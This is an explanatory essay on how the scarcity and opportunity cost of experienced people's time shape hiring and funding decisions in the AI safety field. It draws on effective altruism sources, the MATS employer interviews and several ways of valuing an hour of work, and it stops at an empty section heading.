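# The opportunity cost of skilled people's time in AI safety, and how it shapes hiring and project choices

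## What opportunity cost means, and how money and people have balanced in AI safety

The opportunity cost of an hour is the value of the best other use of it. The idea comes from economics, but people who work on AI safety rely on it unusually heavily, because many of them believe that their field has few experienced people and that an hour of these people's work is worth far more than they are paid for it.

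The opportunity cost of spending time on a task is the value of the best other use of that time. Suppose a researcher at a small AI safety nonprofit, who earns $100 an hour, spends an eight-hour day screening job applications. She would otherwise have spent the day fixing a broken experiment, and her director would pay up to $400 for each extra hour of that work, so the opportunity cost of the screening is $3,200. If she could also have spent the day coaching a junior colleague, which the director would value at $2,000, the cost is still $3,200, because she could have done only one of the two. Her $800 in wages has no bearing on whether she should have been screening, because the nonprofit would have paid it whatever she did.

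The $400 is her value of time, the most her organisation should be willing to pay for one more hour of her work. Economists call the value of one additional unit its marginal value, and it can be far from the average. If her work over a 2,000-hour year is worth $1 million to the nonprofit, she averages $500 an hour. But if she misses a day in a slow week, only the least useful item on her list goes undone. A day lost just before a deadline may be worth much more than the average.

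Her day of screening applications is well spent if her eye for candidates leads to a better hire and the improvement is worth more than $3,200. It is not if an operations colleague whose time is worth $60 an hour could have done the job equally well in two days, at a cost of $960. That depends on whether someone outside research can identify a good researcher from a written application. The figure of $400 an hour is also a judgement, and most AI safety nonprofits can't check such guesses against revenue, as a company could, because they sell nothing.

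### The field and its size

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or systems pursuing aims their makers never intended. Alignment research tries to prevent the last of these. The field also includes a good deal of policy work and advocacy. Much of its early money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and arithmetic to try to work out how their donations and careers can do the most good.

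Research nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR run experiments and test AI models. The AI companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the models and also employ safety teams. Nonprofits get most of their money from grants, and the largest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set it up, and it has directed more than $8 billion to various causes since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. 80,000 Hours, another nonprofit, advises people on how to do good with their careers. Training programmes such as MATS place newcomers with experienced researchers, who supervise their work for some months.

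The most detailed recent public count of people working in AI safety is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese listed every organisation he could find, looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made an intuitive guess at the full-time staff of each. He estimated about 1,100 people in total, with 600 on technical work and 500 on non-technical work, up from his estimate of 400 for 2022.

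The total is probably too low. McAleese credits Anthropic with 40 technical safety researchers. The data firm Glass.ai searched public profiles for a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson, which Mint ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* in 2026. It found 119 safety staff at Anthropic and 373 across four AI companies, and Anthropic objected that even 119 was far too low. The two counts don't measure quite the same thing, since Glass.ai included security staff, temporary fellows and people paid bounties for finding bugs. Still, McAleese concedes that his method misses people who work on safety part of the time. One of his readers noticed that his figures for past years go up with each revision, and inferred that the current technical figure might need to rise by 50 to 100%. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that the number of people working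 on misalignment is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands.

The growth rate is less certain than the total. McAleese fits a curve that rises 21% a year for technical staff, but he gives each organisation its present size in every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. This inflates the early numbers and so understates growth. The jump from 400 to 1,100 overstates it, because some of the increase comes from a longer list of organisations. We can safely say little more than that the field has grown fast from a very small base.

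### Short of people or short of money

*Talent vs. funding constraints*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the distinction with two imaginary organisations of ten staff each. Organisation A has $5 million a year but has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has less than $1 million, which barely covers its costs, and has had to pass over several good people who wrote in asking for work. A is talent-constrained because a lack of suitable people holds it back more than a lack of money does, while B is funding-constrained because money is the greater limit.

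A whole field can be short of funding or short of skilled people, and 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) offers a test. If adding one paid worker with a certain skill would produce much more progress than adding that worker's salary in cash, the field is short of that skill. One way to find out is to ask the field's leaders how much funding they would give up for a particular hire.

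One objection to calling a field talent-constrained is that a shortage of researchers means little unless the salary is specified. In *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, by the blogger agent18, a reader compares this to onions, which nobody runs out of except at a given price, such as ten rupees a kilo. If an organisation is desperate for researchers but cannot afford to raise its pay, its problem looks a lot like a shortage of money. 80,000 Hours had partly anticipated this objection in 2015. It granted that money can always buy some progress, but argued that doing so in a talent-constrained field is slow and expensive, because a funder must pay very high salaries or wait years while people train. Talent and funding constraints are therefore two ends of a scale, and a field's place on it depends on prices and on how long people are prepared to wait.

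agent18's own complaint was that organisations said they were short of talent while they turned good people away. In 2018 Open Philanthropy set out to hire five generalist researchers and received more than 100 strong applications from people who shared its aims. It interviewed 59, gave 17 a paid trial and hired five. agent18 took this as evidence against a shortage. It is evidence against a shortage of promising applicants. But agent18 also reports that Open Philanthropy felt unable to put more recruits to good use, and an organisation with too few people to manage newcomers will look, from an applicant's side, exactly like one with a glut of talent. Todd's colleagues had conceded part of the point by then, in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*: a field runs short of specific skills and rarely of "talent" in general.

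### How the balance has moved

In 2015 Todd believed that AI safety had more money than people to spend it on. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for safety research through the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy added about $1 million, the amount it thought was needed to fund the remaining good proposals. Two university centres had won large grants but might not be able to fill their posts. Todd also knew of billionaires who wanted to fund safety researchers but thought too few were worth funding. He thought higher salaries would not help much, because few people were interested and the skills took years to learn. In 80,000 Hours, he recommended that fewer people earn to give (take a well-paid job to donate much of the income) and that more do the work themselves. He expected the imbalance to grow over the following two to five years.

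Six years later he thought it had. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, written in July 2021, Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes, up from roughly $10 billion in 2015, or about 37% a year. He put the number of active members at 7,400, of whom some 2,600 were "committed", and their growth at 10 to 20% a year between 2018 and 2020. Donors were actually spending only about $420 million a year, around 1% of what they had committed. To show what this meant he worked through an example with what he called "semi-made-up numbers":

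| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed funds | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| People | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly cost of employing 30% of them at $100,000 each | $75 million | $225 million |
| Yearly income from the funds at 2%, without touching the capital | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Left over each year | $125 million | $775 million |

Todd called the surplus a "funding overhang". He estimated that a new donor would typically have to give more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million, to match one extra person well suited to lead research, run a big project or judge grants. For junior and supporting roles, his range was $400,000 to $4 million.

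Todd was well placed to make these estimates, but he said they were guesses and thought the $46 billion could easily be off by $10 billion. They also cover all of effective altruism, including global health, where he saw a much smaller surplus. Their biggest weakness is that some $16.5 billion of the money was the paper wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried and his partners at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had not existed in 2015. Without it, committed funds grew by about 24% a year, still faster than the number of people, but not by much. Todd warned that the value of FTX could easily fall by 80%.

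By October 2021 he regretted the word "overhang". In a talk that became 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he said that "talent constrained" had made it sound easy to get a job, and "funding overhang" now made it sound easy to get a grant. Neither was easy. Funders had plenty of money, but only for projects that met a very high standard.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and lost more than 80% of its value. For years, grantmakers had told the alignment researcher John Wentworth that they had money left over after funding every project they found promising. His *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), published that July, reported that this had reversed within a month or two. Wentworth was relaying casual conversations, but figures from the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), which backs many individual researchers, also suggest that money had become scarce,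 at least for small grants. At the end of 2022, the fund raised its bar to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. On 3 July 2023 it held $992,870, about one month's spending. In September one of its managers, Linchuan Zhang, expected it to fall short by $450,000 a month for the next six months, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023).

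Todd's arithmetic doesn't explain how a surplus of $775 million a year could vanish so fast. Without the FTX money, the remaining $33.5 billion in his example would still yield $670 million a year, about three times what the people cost. But the example compares people with committed wealth, which can't be spent on salaries until its owners release it. If they release it slowly, a fund can run out of money even though they have plenty left. Demand for funding had also jumped. One commenter on Wentworth's post recalled that FTX had funded projects freely and drawn many newcomers into the field, who then all turned to the remaining funders at once. Another calculated that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $70 million on AI safety in 2022, with a median grant of $239,000, against about $5 million and a median of $19,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. He concluded that the funding shortage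 had affected individuals and small projects more than established organisations.

Even then, a commenter from FAR, a research nonprofit, wrote that it could certainly use more money but would still rather hire someone above its hiring bar than have that person take a lucrative job and donate. The commenter said the two options were "a lot closer" than they used to be.

By late 2026, people again expect funding to be plentiful. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the organization might grow a lot. Anthropic's stock market listing has also created new fortunes that its founders and some of its staff plan to give away, though KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027. This expectation may change too, since much of the expected money is in the shares of one company, as it was in 2021.

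The balance between money and people matters to an organisation because it sets the rate at which one can be traded for the other. As 80,000 Hours put it in 2015, "there's always some conversion rate between money and talent". Suppose the researcher with the stack of applications could pay an outside recruiter $3,000 to handle them and get her day back. In 2021, if Todd was right, that $3,000 would otherwise have stayed invested, and she should have paid without much thought. In the summer of 2023, it was about a sixth of a typical grant from a fund that was turning people away. Her experiment might have been worth as much to the world in both years, but each hour of her time was worth fewer dollars in 2023 because the money had better uses elsewhere.

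## Why money does not quickly buy skilled people who know the field

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. But its main constraint is staff time, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

Whether more money would help with hiring depends on what is in short supply. An employer who complains that she can't find people may mean that the right people don't exist, that she has nobody to manage them, that she can't pay them, or that she has never looked beyond her own circle. A bigger budget directly fixes only the pay problem.

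### Hiring costs time before it saves any

Outsiders often asked GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, why it didn't research more charities in its early years. When GiveWell answered that it had too few staff but enough money to hire more, they asked what it had to lose by hiring, since at worst it would get the same amount done.

According to GiveWell's *We can't (simply) buy capacity* (2013), some of its hires and trial hires took more staff time than they saved, although those who worked out were worth the investment many times over. Before senior staff can hand over work, they usually have to do it themselves, often with several false starts, to learn which parts matter and what a good result looks like. They look for candidates through people they trust, try one out, discuss each assignment and only then make an offer. The new employee still needs training, and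 somebody has to keep checking which tasks they can do unaided. The time from the start of the search to a new hire's first day can be 6 to 12 months or more, and the job may have changed by then.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a new analyst takes up eight hours of a senior colleague's week for six months, or 208 hours, before anyone can rely on her work. After that, she saves the colleague five hours a week, net of supervision. The colleague recovers the 208 hours after another 42 weeks, about 16 months after the analyst started, not counting any time spent on the search. A higher salary might attract a better analyst but would do little to shorten the training.

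GiveWell offered almost no evidence for its account, because it couldn't discuss individual employees in public. It suggested that doubtful readers ask people they knew at young organisations, and the head of another research institute with a similar budget commented that all of it rang true. GiveWell's experience with contractors is more persuasive. It bought bookkeeping and simple web development from them with far less trouble. In both cases it could say exactly what it wanted, and could tell fairly well from a CV who could do it. For research analysts and their managers, it couldn't specify the work exactly or judge from a CV who could do it. The same is true of most AI safety research.

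### Context, trust and supervision

Context, the working knowledge of a field's arguments, people, organisations and priorities, is hard to get from reading. A newcomer to AI policy in Washington can look up which agencies exist, but not which congressional aide will return a call or whether a proposal stands a better chance now or next spring. In interviews late in 2025, employers told MATS Research, which runs the training programme of the same name, that people learn such things by working in government or under someone who has. Safety work on an AI company's products is even harder to learn from outside. An engineer who makes a model less likely to produce harmful output must also avoid making it worse at following instructions or writing code, and nobody can practise that without access to the company's systems. The companies therefore fill many of these posts with their own engineers.

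People in the field disagree about how long newcomers take to learn enough about it. Several managers at field-building and governance organisations think a competent senior professional can learn enough for most operations and management jobs in weeks, and one described a hire with no AI safety experience who did so. A former head of a small AI safety group doubts it, unless the newcomer gets far more individual mentoring than anyone is likely to provide. They may have different jobs in mind, since an accountant needs to know much less about AI safety than someone who decides which research to fund.

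Another reason trust takes time is that a manager can explain the field to a newcomer but can only learn how good the newcomer's judgement is by watching them use it. GiveWell ran into serious problems when it relied on new employees' work before checking it. Even three months may be too short, since employers told MATS that a fellowship of that length often doesn't show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

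Newcomers get context and a chance to prove themselves from experienced colleagues, who can supervise only so many people at once. If a nonprofit has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, it has room for 12 juniors. It may have the money to hire an excellent thirteenth, but then someone would get too little attention or a senior researcher would do less research. Juniors whom nobody trains also don't become seniors who could train others, which prolongs the shortage of supervisors.

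Coefficient Giving has the same difficulty. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026) appealed for applicants to its AI teams and reported that their hiring rounds routinely ended with fewer hires than the teams wanted. When asked whether the jobs were really for senior people, lukeprog replied that several colleagues had come straight from university and done well, but that the team could take on only so many recent graduates before it needed more experienced managers.

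### Shared aims, rival employers and poor information

An employer who can measure results can hire people who don't care about the goal and pay them for what they produce. Much AI safety research doesn't allow this. Suppose a researcher spends a year on a method for detecting deception in AI models, and it detects none. Her director may be unable to tell whether the models were honest or the method was useless. If he pays her by the paper, she can publish plenty without making any model safer. So he looks for someone who shares his goal and will drop the project unprompted when it stops looking useful.

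Generous pay can make such people harder to identify, because it also attracts applicants who mainly want the money. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried about recruits who come for the money and not the mission. Employers can't observe motives directly, so some check whether candidates have attended the right events or know the right vocabulary, which mostly shows how long they have been around the field. A civil servant with 20 years' experience may fail that screen despite caring just as much about the problem.

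Safety organisations compete with other employers for many of the same people. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites Zeki Data, a firm that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Zeki found that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022 and Anthropic's by 152%, both from a small base. Few of these people work on safety, but many have skills that safety organisations need.

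Even very rich companies struggle to keep skilled people. Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but by the third quarter of 2026 that had fallen to about two. Current and former staff told Nolan that rivals' offers of cash and shares were part of the reason, along with low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. Some also missed the open-ended research that had drawn them there. Axios found that leading researchers care about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to follow their own technical approach. A safety nonprofit can offer some of them that freedom but can rarely match the computing power. It is left with a vacancy if one of its researchers joins Anthropic's safety team, even though the field may lose nothing.

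Employers and candidates also know too little about each other. Some of GiveWell's best hires had looked borderline on paper and in interviews, while some apparent stars were a poor fit. AI tools have since made applications easier to write and harder to judge. One AI safety organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and a recruiter elsewhere met candidates who couldn't talk about the experience on their CVs.

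Candidates often can't tell which experience counts, or whether a call for more people is meant for them. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to lukeprog that he no longer urged friends who seemed suitable to answer such calls. In his view, organisations said they were desperate, thousands of clever people put a lot of work into applying, and the organisations then wanted none of them. If suitable people have stopped applying as a result, some employers are short of candidates partly because of how they treated earlier applicants.

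### Would a high enough price work?

There are several reasons to think that money doesn't easily buy skilled people. If it did, employers could end a shortage by paying enough. People in effective altruism once assumed it did, so earning to give looked at least as good as doing the work oneself, because the donation would hire somebody else just as good.

Two people are often a poor substitute for one who is twice as good. If one of two traders at rival firms thinks twice as fast as the other, she gets to every good opportunity first. If the best opportunities are worth ten times as much as the rest, she is worth ten times as much as her rival, and his firm won't catch up by hiring another trader like him. The same may be true of research, where choosing the right question can matter more than the hours spent on it.

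Such people are also expensive. Someone who could be a successful trader might earn $1 million a year in finance, or several times that. At $1 million a year, $10 billion buys 10,000 years of work. That is 250 careers of 40 years, or enough to employ all 600 technical staff in McAleese's 2025 count for nearly 17 years. Coefficient Giving alone is on course to commit $1 billion this year, so cost is a weaker objection than it was in 2021.

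A better objection is that many of these people don't much want more money. Once they earn enough to be comfortable, their work, their colleagues or the city they live in may matter more to them than a raise, and a mathematician absorbed in a problem may turn down any plausible offer. Some altruists will take a pay cut to work on AI safety, but if they would otherwise have donated the difference, the saving is smaller than it looks. Hiring people who come purely for the salary again raises the problem that research is hard to check. To make good use of them, an organisation would first need more managers and better ways of judging work, which money can't quickly provide either.

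The argument relies too heavily on finance as a guide to who is talented. A brilliant young historian may have no prospect of a job outside academia that pays more than $90,000, and there are far more brilliant young historians than academic posts for them. A safety organisation that needed one could probably afford to hire her, but it would struggle to tell in advance which of the many candidates would turn out to be brilliant.

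In 2021, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in effective altruism, described itself as a straightforward counterexample. It had used its funding to hire many researchers to work on the long-term future, including some who would not otherwise have done so, and had found many more it would hire if it had the money. A grantmaker who had repeatedly recommended grants to Rethink was not convinced. He had not yet seen useful research from the new recruits, though he acknowledged that they had barely started, and he expected Rethink to be hard to expand because its work required so much context. He also argued that Rethink was not recruiting from the open job market, since most of its candidates had spent years around effective altruism and belonged to a pool that other people had built.

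Rethink replied that it had hired people whom others had missed. One had applied unsuccessfully to quite a few effective altruist organisations, and later worked with the philosopher William MacAskill. Another said that before joining in 2018 they had only subscribed to a newsletter and donated to GiveWell's recommended charities. Rethink also saw nothing wrong with hiring from a pool that others had built. That pool contained far more promising junior researchers than there were jobs with a manager to supervise them.

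Both sides could be right. Rethink was able to use money to hire researchers quickly in 2021 because it had people to manage them and because others had already spent years getting candidates interested. The next organisation to try this might also have done well, but the tenth would probably have found fewer good candidates left, and developing new ones would have taken years. At that early stage, Rethink had also not yet shown that the new researchers' work would be worth the cost.

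### What 23 interviews found in 2025

The fullest recent evidence on how employers see the problem comes from the 23 MATS Research interviews, which John Teichman conducted in the last quarter of 2025. He spoke to hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of whom led teams or programmes or had founded organisations. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, safety businesses, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most worked on technical safety, and some on policy and governance.

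In their account, talented juniors are arriving in large numbers, but there are too few senior people to supervise them, even where there is money to pay everyone. Organisations therefore become extremely selective. They look for people who need little supervision and can contribute at once, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction. Because a bad hire would waste scarce supervision, organisations want strong evidence before making an offer.

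Employers most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, followed by a strong recommendation from a colleague whose standards they know. They give both more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. They give little weight to general academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships have therefore become a main route into jobs, since a mentor who has watched a fellow work for months can tell an employer what she is like. An able outsider can apply for a year and get nowhere because nobody the employer trusts has seen him work.

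Employers disagreed about how to get such evidence more efficiently. Some wanted longer trials in realistic conditions. Others suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many candidates. Four weeks may be enough to learn whether someone can work well in a particular team, but finding out whether they can run their own project takes longer. Teichman also reported a less demanding suggestion, that mentors could fill in a standard assessment of each fellow, covering qualities such as judgement, speed, communication and independence, so that one employer could use what another had learned.

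Supervision wasn't everyone's problem. A few larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them.

The interviewees thought AI tools were making experience more valuable, even though the tools could do some of the work. Senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed and tell the tool how to fix it, while junior engineers often accept what they get, and someone has to rewrite it later. Within two to five years, organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people who could choose research directions, deal with people outside the field and direct AI systems. Hiring fewer juniors could make the shortage of experienced people worse in the long run, because many seniors learned to tell good code from bad by doing routine work.

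Teichman presented the study as a synthesis of impressions. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, so it may have missed employers it knows less well. Teichman rarely says how many interviewees held a particular view, and his findings on governance rest on fewer conversations. MATS also runs fellowships and was seeking donations, so it has an interest in concluding that fellowships matter. But GiveWell, which had no fellowship to promote, had described much the same difficulties 12 years earlier.

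The forecasts are less reliable than the descriptions of current hiring. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar report from 2024 had held up, Teichman said that nobody had formally checked. His impression was that its main types of researcher still made sense but that demand among them was shifting. Interviewees know whom they turned down last month, but whether they will want fewer juniors in 2030 depends on AI tools, which have already changed since he interviewed them.

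### Senior posts and junior posts

These interviews help to explain agent18's complaint that organisations said they were short of talent but still turned good people away. Organisations were using "talent-constrained" to describe two kinds of job.

For senior posts, organisations would like to hire everyone who clears the bar, but the bar is high even for able people who already share their aims. They want people who are ready to run a research group or manage an organisation's operations, or who have a record of expertise in a subject. Such people add little to existing managers' workload because they either manage others or can work without much help, so a second good candidate is as welcome as the first if there is money for both.

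Junior posts have broader requirements, so more people meet them. Training is often a large part of a junior post's purpose, and the new hire needs close supervision. An organisation may care a great deal about getting the best applicant, who might be three times as useful to it as one who is merely very good. But it will still turn good applicants away, because even a manager who did nothing but train juniors couldn't look after dozens of them.

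The line between senior and junior candidates is blurred and doesn't follow age. A 25-year-old who can set her own direction counts as senior, while a vice-president from another industry may need a year of help. Confusing the two can do harm. For example, a capable 23-year-old management consultant might hear that AI safety is desperate for good people, leave her job, and spend a year applying for junior posts that each have a dozen strong candidates. But the shortage is of senior people, and she could have done more for the field by spending that year learning to manage people in her old job. Employers could prevent much of this by publishing the number of applicants per place and describing exactly what kind of people they would hire in any number.

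### A test for what is short

An employer with an empty post can work out what she lacks by imagining one change at a time and asking whether it would let her hire someone good within a year.

| Suppose that | If the post would then be filled, the shortage is of |
|---|---|
| a donor doubled the salary budget and promised to keep it there for three years | money |
| an experienced manager joined, with time to supervise | supervision |
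| the five best applicants from outside the community each did a paid trial | willingness to look outside |
| none of these would help, but a trusted person who could work alone became free | people |

The donor's promise matters because, as GiveWell found, an organisation can't sensibly make permanent hires with money it may not receive again. If more than one change might work, she should start with the cheapest. By its own account, Rethink Priorities was short of money in 2021, while Open Philanthropy seems to have been short of supervision in 2018. If headcount rules are the obstacle, none of the four changes will help until someone alters the rules.

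She can answer the first two questions by reviewing her last hiring round. If it included people she would have hired with more money or another manager, then she did not lack suitable people. The third question is harder, because she can't judge outsiders from their CVs. One AI safety organisation gave work trials to candidates with impressive operations careers and found several of them surprisingly weak, while a candidate with a less obvious background excelled. She won't know whether the people she needs exist until she has tried something similar.

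*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) takes up the same question for the field as a whole. It looks for machine-learning researchers among some 3 million employees of consulting firms, estimating their number from LinkedIn CVs and then testing what they can do in a work trial lasting several days. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The mathematicians will need much longer than 12 days to learn the field, and if they need close supervision, the institute will have to find people who can provide it.

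## How to put a value on an hour of someone's time

The researcher who spent a day screening job applications earned $100 an hour, but her director valued an extra hour of her work at $400. There are at least five ways to estimate the value of an hour, ranging from easy ones based on pay, which anyone can look up, to hard ones that require guessing how much good the work does.

### Starting from pay

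The simplest method is to double the hourly wage. The US Department of Health and Human Services does this when it estimates what a new regulation will cost employers in staff time. The doubling is a default allowance for benefits, payroll taxes, office space and administration. In *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, Kearsley (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who earns $74.58 an hour, whose working time is therefore worth $149.16 an hour. By the same rule, an hour of the researcher's time is worth $200. For time that people lose outside work, the department uses the median wage after tax, $20.27 an hour.

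Employers pay for labour only up to the value of what it produces, according to *Valuing Time in U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Baxter, Robinson and Hammitt, 2017). The cost of employing someone is therefore a minimum estimate of what their time is worth to the employer. If a director would hire three more researchers like one he already employs, at the same pay, but can't find them, their work must be worth more to him than it costs. Every organisation that can't find enough skilled people is in this position, so pay is least reliable as a measure of the value of time in the places where people most want to know it.

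A researcher can also misjudge the value of her own evenings if she goes by her wage. *Objections to 'value of my time arguments'* points out that someone on a fixed salary can't exchange an extra hour for more pay. This is an objection to the common argument that nobody who earns more than £20 an hour should spend an hour saving £20.

The second method divides what a person could earn elsewhere by the hours she would work there. If an AI company would pay a researcher $500,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work, her time is worth $250 an hour by this method. This corrects for the lower pay that nonprofit staff accept because they care about the cause. It also measures what she gives up by staying and, if she would have donated the extra money, what the charities she would have supported lose.

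However, a person's best outside offer depends on how useful she is to the company making it, which may want her for work unrelated to safety. If a historian's best outside offer is $90,000 a year, this method values her time at $45 an hour, even if a safety organisation has nobody else who can do her job.

A full-time job offer is also a poor guide to the price of one more hour. *The Impact you can (and can’t) Make in an Hour*, by a blogger named Ruthie, gives the example of a teacher who earns $40,000 for 40 weeks' work, or $1,000 a week. In the summer he can probably find only a $10-an-hour job, which pays $400 a week. He averages about $860 a week over the whole year, but if he takes a week off in July he loses only $400, less than half the average.

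### Starting from the cost of a replacement

The third method divides the yearly cost of a new employee by the number of hours the hire frees for someone else. A manager at the Animal Welfare Fund, a grantmaker in effective altruism, did this calculation while the fund was hiring. The manager assumed that the best candidate would cost up to $120,000 a year in salary and benefits and work 40 hours a week. Managing and reviewing the work would take up five of those hours, so the hire would free 35 hours of senior staff time a week. Over 52 weeks that is 1,820 hours, at just under $66 each. A candidate half as good would free 910 hours for the same money, at just under $132 each.

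If an organisation can buy back as many of a senior person's hours as it likes for $66 each, losing one costs it only $66, however good her work is. But it rarely can, because the $66 figure is right only if each hour the new person works saves a senior colleague a full hour. The analyst in the earlier made-up example saved her colleague only five hours a week once she was trained. At $120,000 a year, each of those hours would cost about $460.

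The value of freed hours also depends on whether staff have a good use for them. The fund's manager assumed that senior staff would spend them finding new grants of $200,000, at 15 hours a grant. A reader pointed out that the fund expected to make only about $2 million of these grants, which meant ten grants and 150 hours of work. Even a candidate a tenth as good as the best would have freed enough time for that. The manager then raised the number of possible grants to between 20 and 30, and assumed that later ones would take longer to find. Thirty would take 800 hours, and the candidate who was half as good could still free that much time. After that, another freed hour might cost $66 and be worth very little.

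Arranging help also takes time. The founder of one effective altruist charity hired a personal assistant, tracked his hours and found that he had saved little time. He spent time coordinating with the assistant, and banks insisted on talking to the account holder.

### Starting from the work

The fourth method is to value an hour by what the person would do with it. The value per hour is the increase in the chance of success, multiplied by the value of success and divided by the hours required. Suppose the researcher needs ten hours to fix her broken experiment, and fixing it would raise the chance of a usable result from 60% to 80%. If the director would pay $20,000 for a usable result, the ten hours are worth $4,000, or $400 each.

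This comes closest to what the director wants to know, but he has to guess every number except perhaps the ten hours. If he is fond of the experiment, he will probably guess high. He may also never find out that a guess was wrong. *How much do you think your time is worth?* describes a hypothetical person who thinks his time is worth "hardly anything", so he cleans a friend's car to save her ten dollars. The only alternative he thinks of is making his own granola, so he concludes that his estimate was right. Someone who starts with a high figure can confirm it in the same way, because she turns down small tasks and fills her days with more ambitious ones.

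The fifth method is to estimate how big a donation would do as much good as the person's work, and divide that by her hours. A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania tried it in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026). The student estimated how much one more junior researcher might reduce the risk, then multiplied that by the number of people at stake and by the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's recommended charities. The result was equivalent to donating about $5.1 million a year, or $2,550 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. More sceptical assumptions about the danger from AI, and about how much research reduces it, lowered the total to between $1 million and $2.5 million a year.

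In May 2026 the student added a correction. The student had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.75% and credited the figure to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, whose actual estimate in 2022 was 25%. Using 25% and keeping the other assumptions the same makes the researcher's time worth roughly $85,000 an hour. The student now endorses the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI Safety research* gives an even wider range, from one life saved per year of work to one every five minutes. At the paper's figure of £2,500 a life, an hour is worth between £1.25 and £30,000.

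An hour of safety research may even have negative value. One reader of the student's calculation argued that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development.

Measuring the value of an hour in donations to global health is also a problem, because a safety nonprofit that pays to save an hour usually takes the money from other safety work. If $100,000 would pay for a year of another equally good researcher's time, an hour of the first researcher's time is worth $50 to the field, no matter how many lives are at stake. It is worth more only to the extent that someone equally good is hard to hire. That is often true of experienced people, but much less often of the juniors the student had in mind.

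### Why an hour saved early may be worth a late wage

All of these methods value an hour by what the person can do now. Mark Xu's *Your Time Might Be More Valuable Than You Think* argues that this is a mistake for anyone whose work is getting more valuable. If a young person saves an hour and spends it working, she gains an hour of experience as well as an hour's output. That experience puts her an hour ahead for the rest of her career, as if she had added an hour at the end, when she is at her best.

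Let *w*(*t*) be her hourly wage after *t* hours of experience. If she has *n* hours now and will have *T* when she retires, her future earnings are the sum of *w*(*t*) from *t* = *n* to *T* − 1. An extra hour adds *w*(*T*), her final wage, rather than *w*(*n*), her present one.

Xu's example is a trader who earns $100 an hour and expects to earn $1,000 after ten more years, or 20,000 hours, of work. If the wage rises steadily, each hour of experience adds 4.5 cents to it. An extra hour of work now therefore earns the trader $100 at once and 4.5 cents in each of the next 20,000 hours, for another $900 in total. If we ignore interest, the trader should pay up to $1,000 to save an hour.

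Money in ten years is worth less than money today because today's money can be invested. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 in ten years is worth $1,000 ÷ 1.07¹⁰ now, or about $500, the figure Xu gives. This slightly understates his case, because the trader receives the extra pay throughout the decade rather than all at the end. With a steadily rising wage, the present value is nearer $750.

For this to be true, the junior researcher has to spend the saved hour on work that teaches her something. Her value must also depend on how many hours she has worked, rather than on her age, credentials or time in a job title, and it must keep rising as she works more. A dishwasher with 20 years' experience, for example, won't get much better in the next ten. She also has to stay in the field. An employer who pays $500 to save an hour of her time may see little of the benefit if she leaves after two years,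 although the field still gains if she goes to another safety organisation.

Finally, work done late must matter at least as much as work done early. Xu, who works on alignment, expected the most valuable research to happen in the ten years before AI transforms the world, which he guessed would be around 2055. Saving a year now would make him more experienced during that decade but wouldn't make the decade any longer. If AI made the trader's skills worthless after six years, the final wage would be only $640. One reader thought early hours were worth more, because people who join a young field shape how it develops. He said he would gladly swap five hours of the Google co-founder Larry Page's time today for five hours of it 20 years earlier.

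AI safety researchers could reasonably take either side. The argument is strongest for a junior researcher who learns quickly and expects at least ten useful years ahead. It is weak for anyone who thinks the important decisions about AI will come within the next three years.

### When one price does not fit every hour

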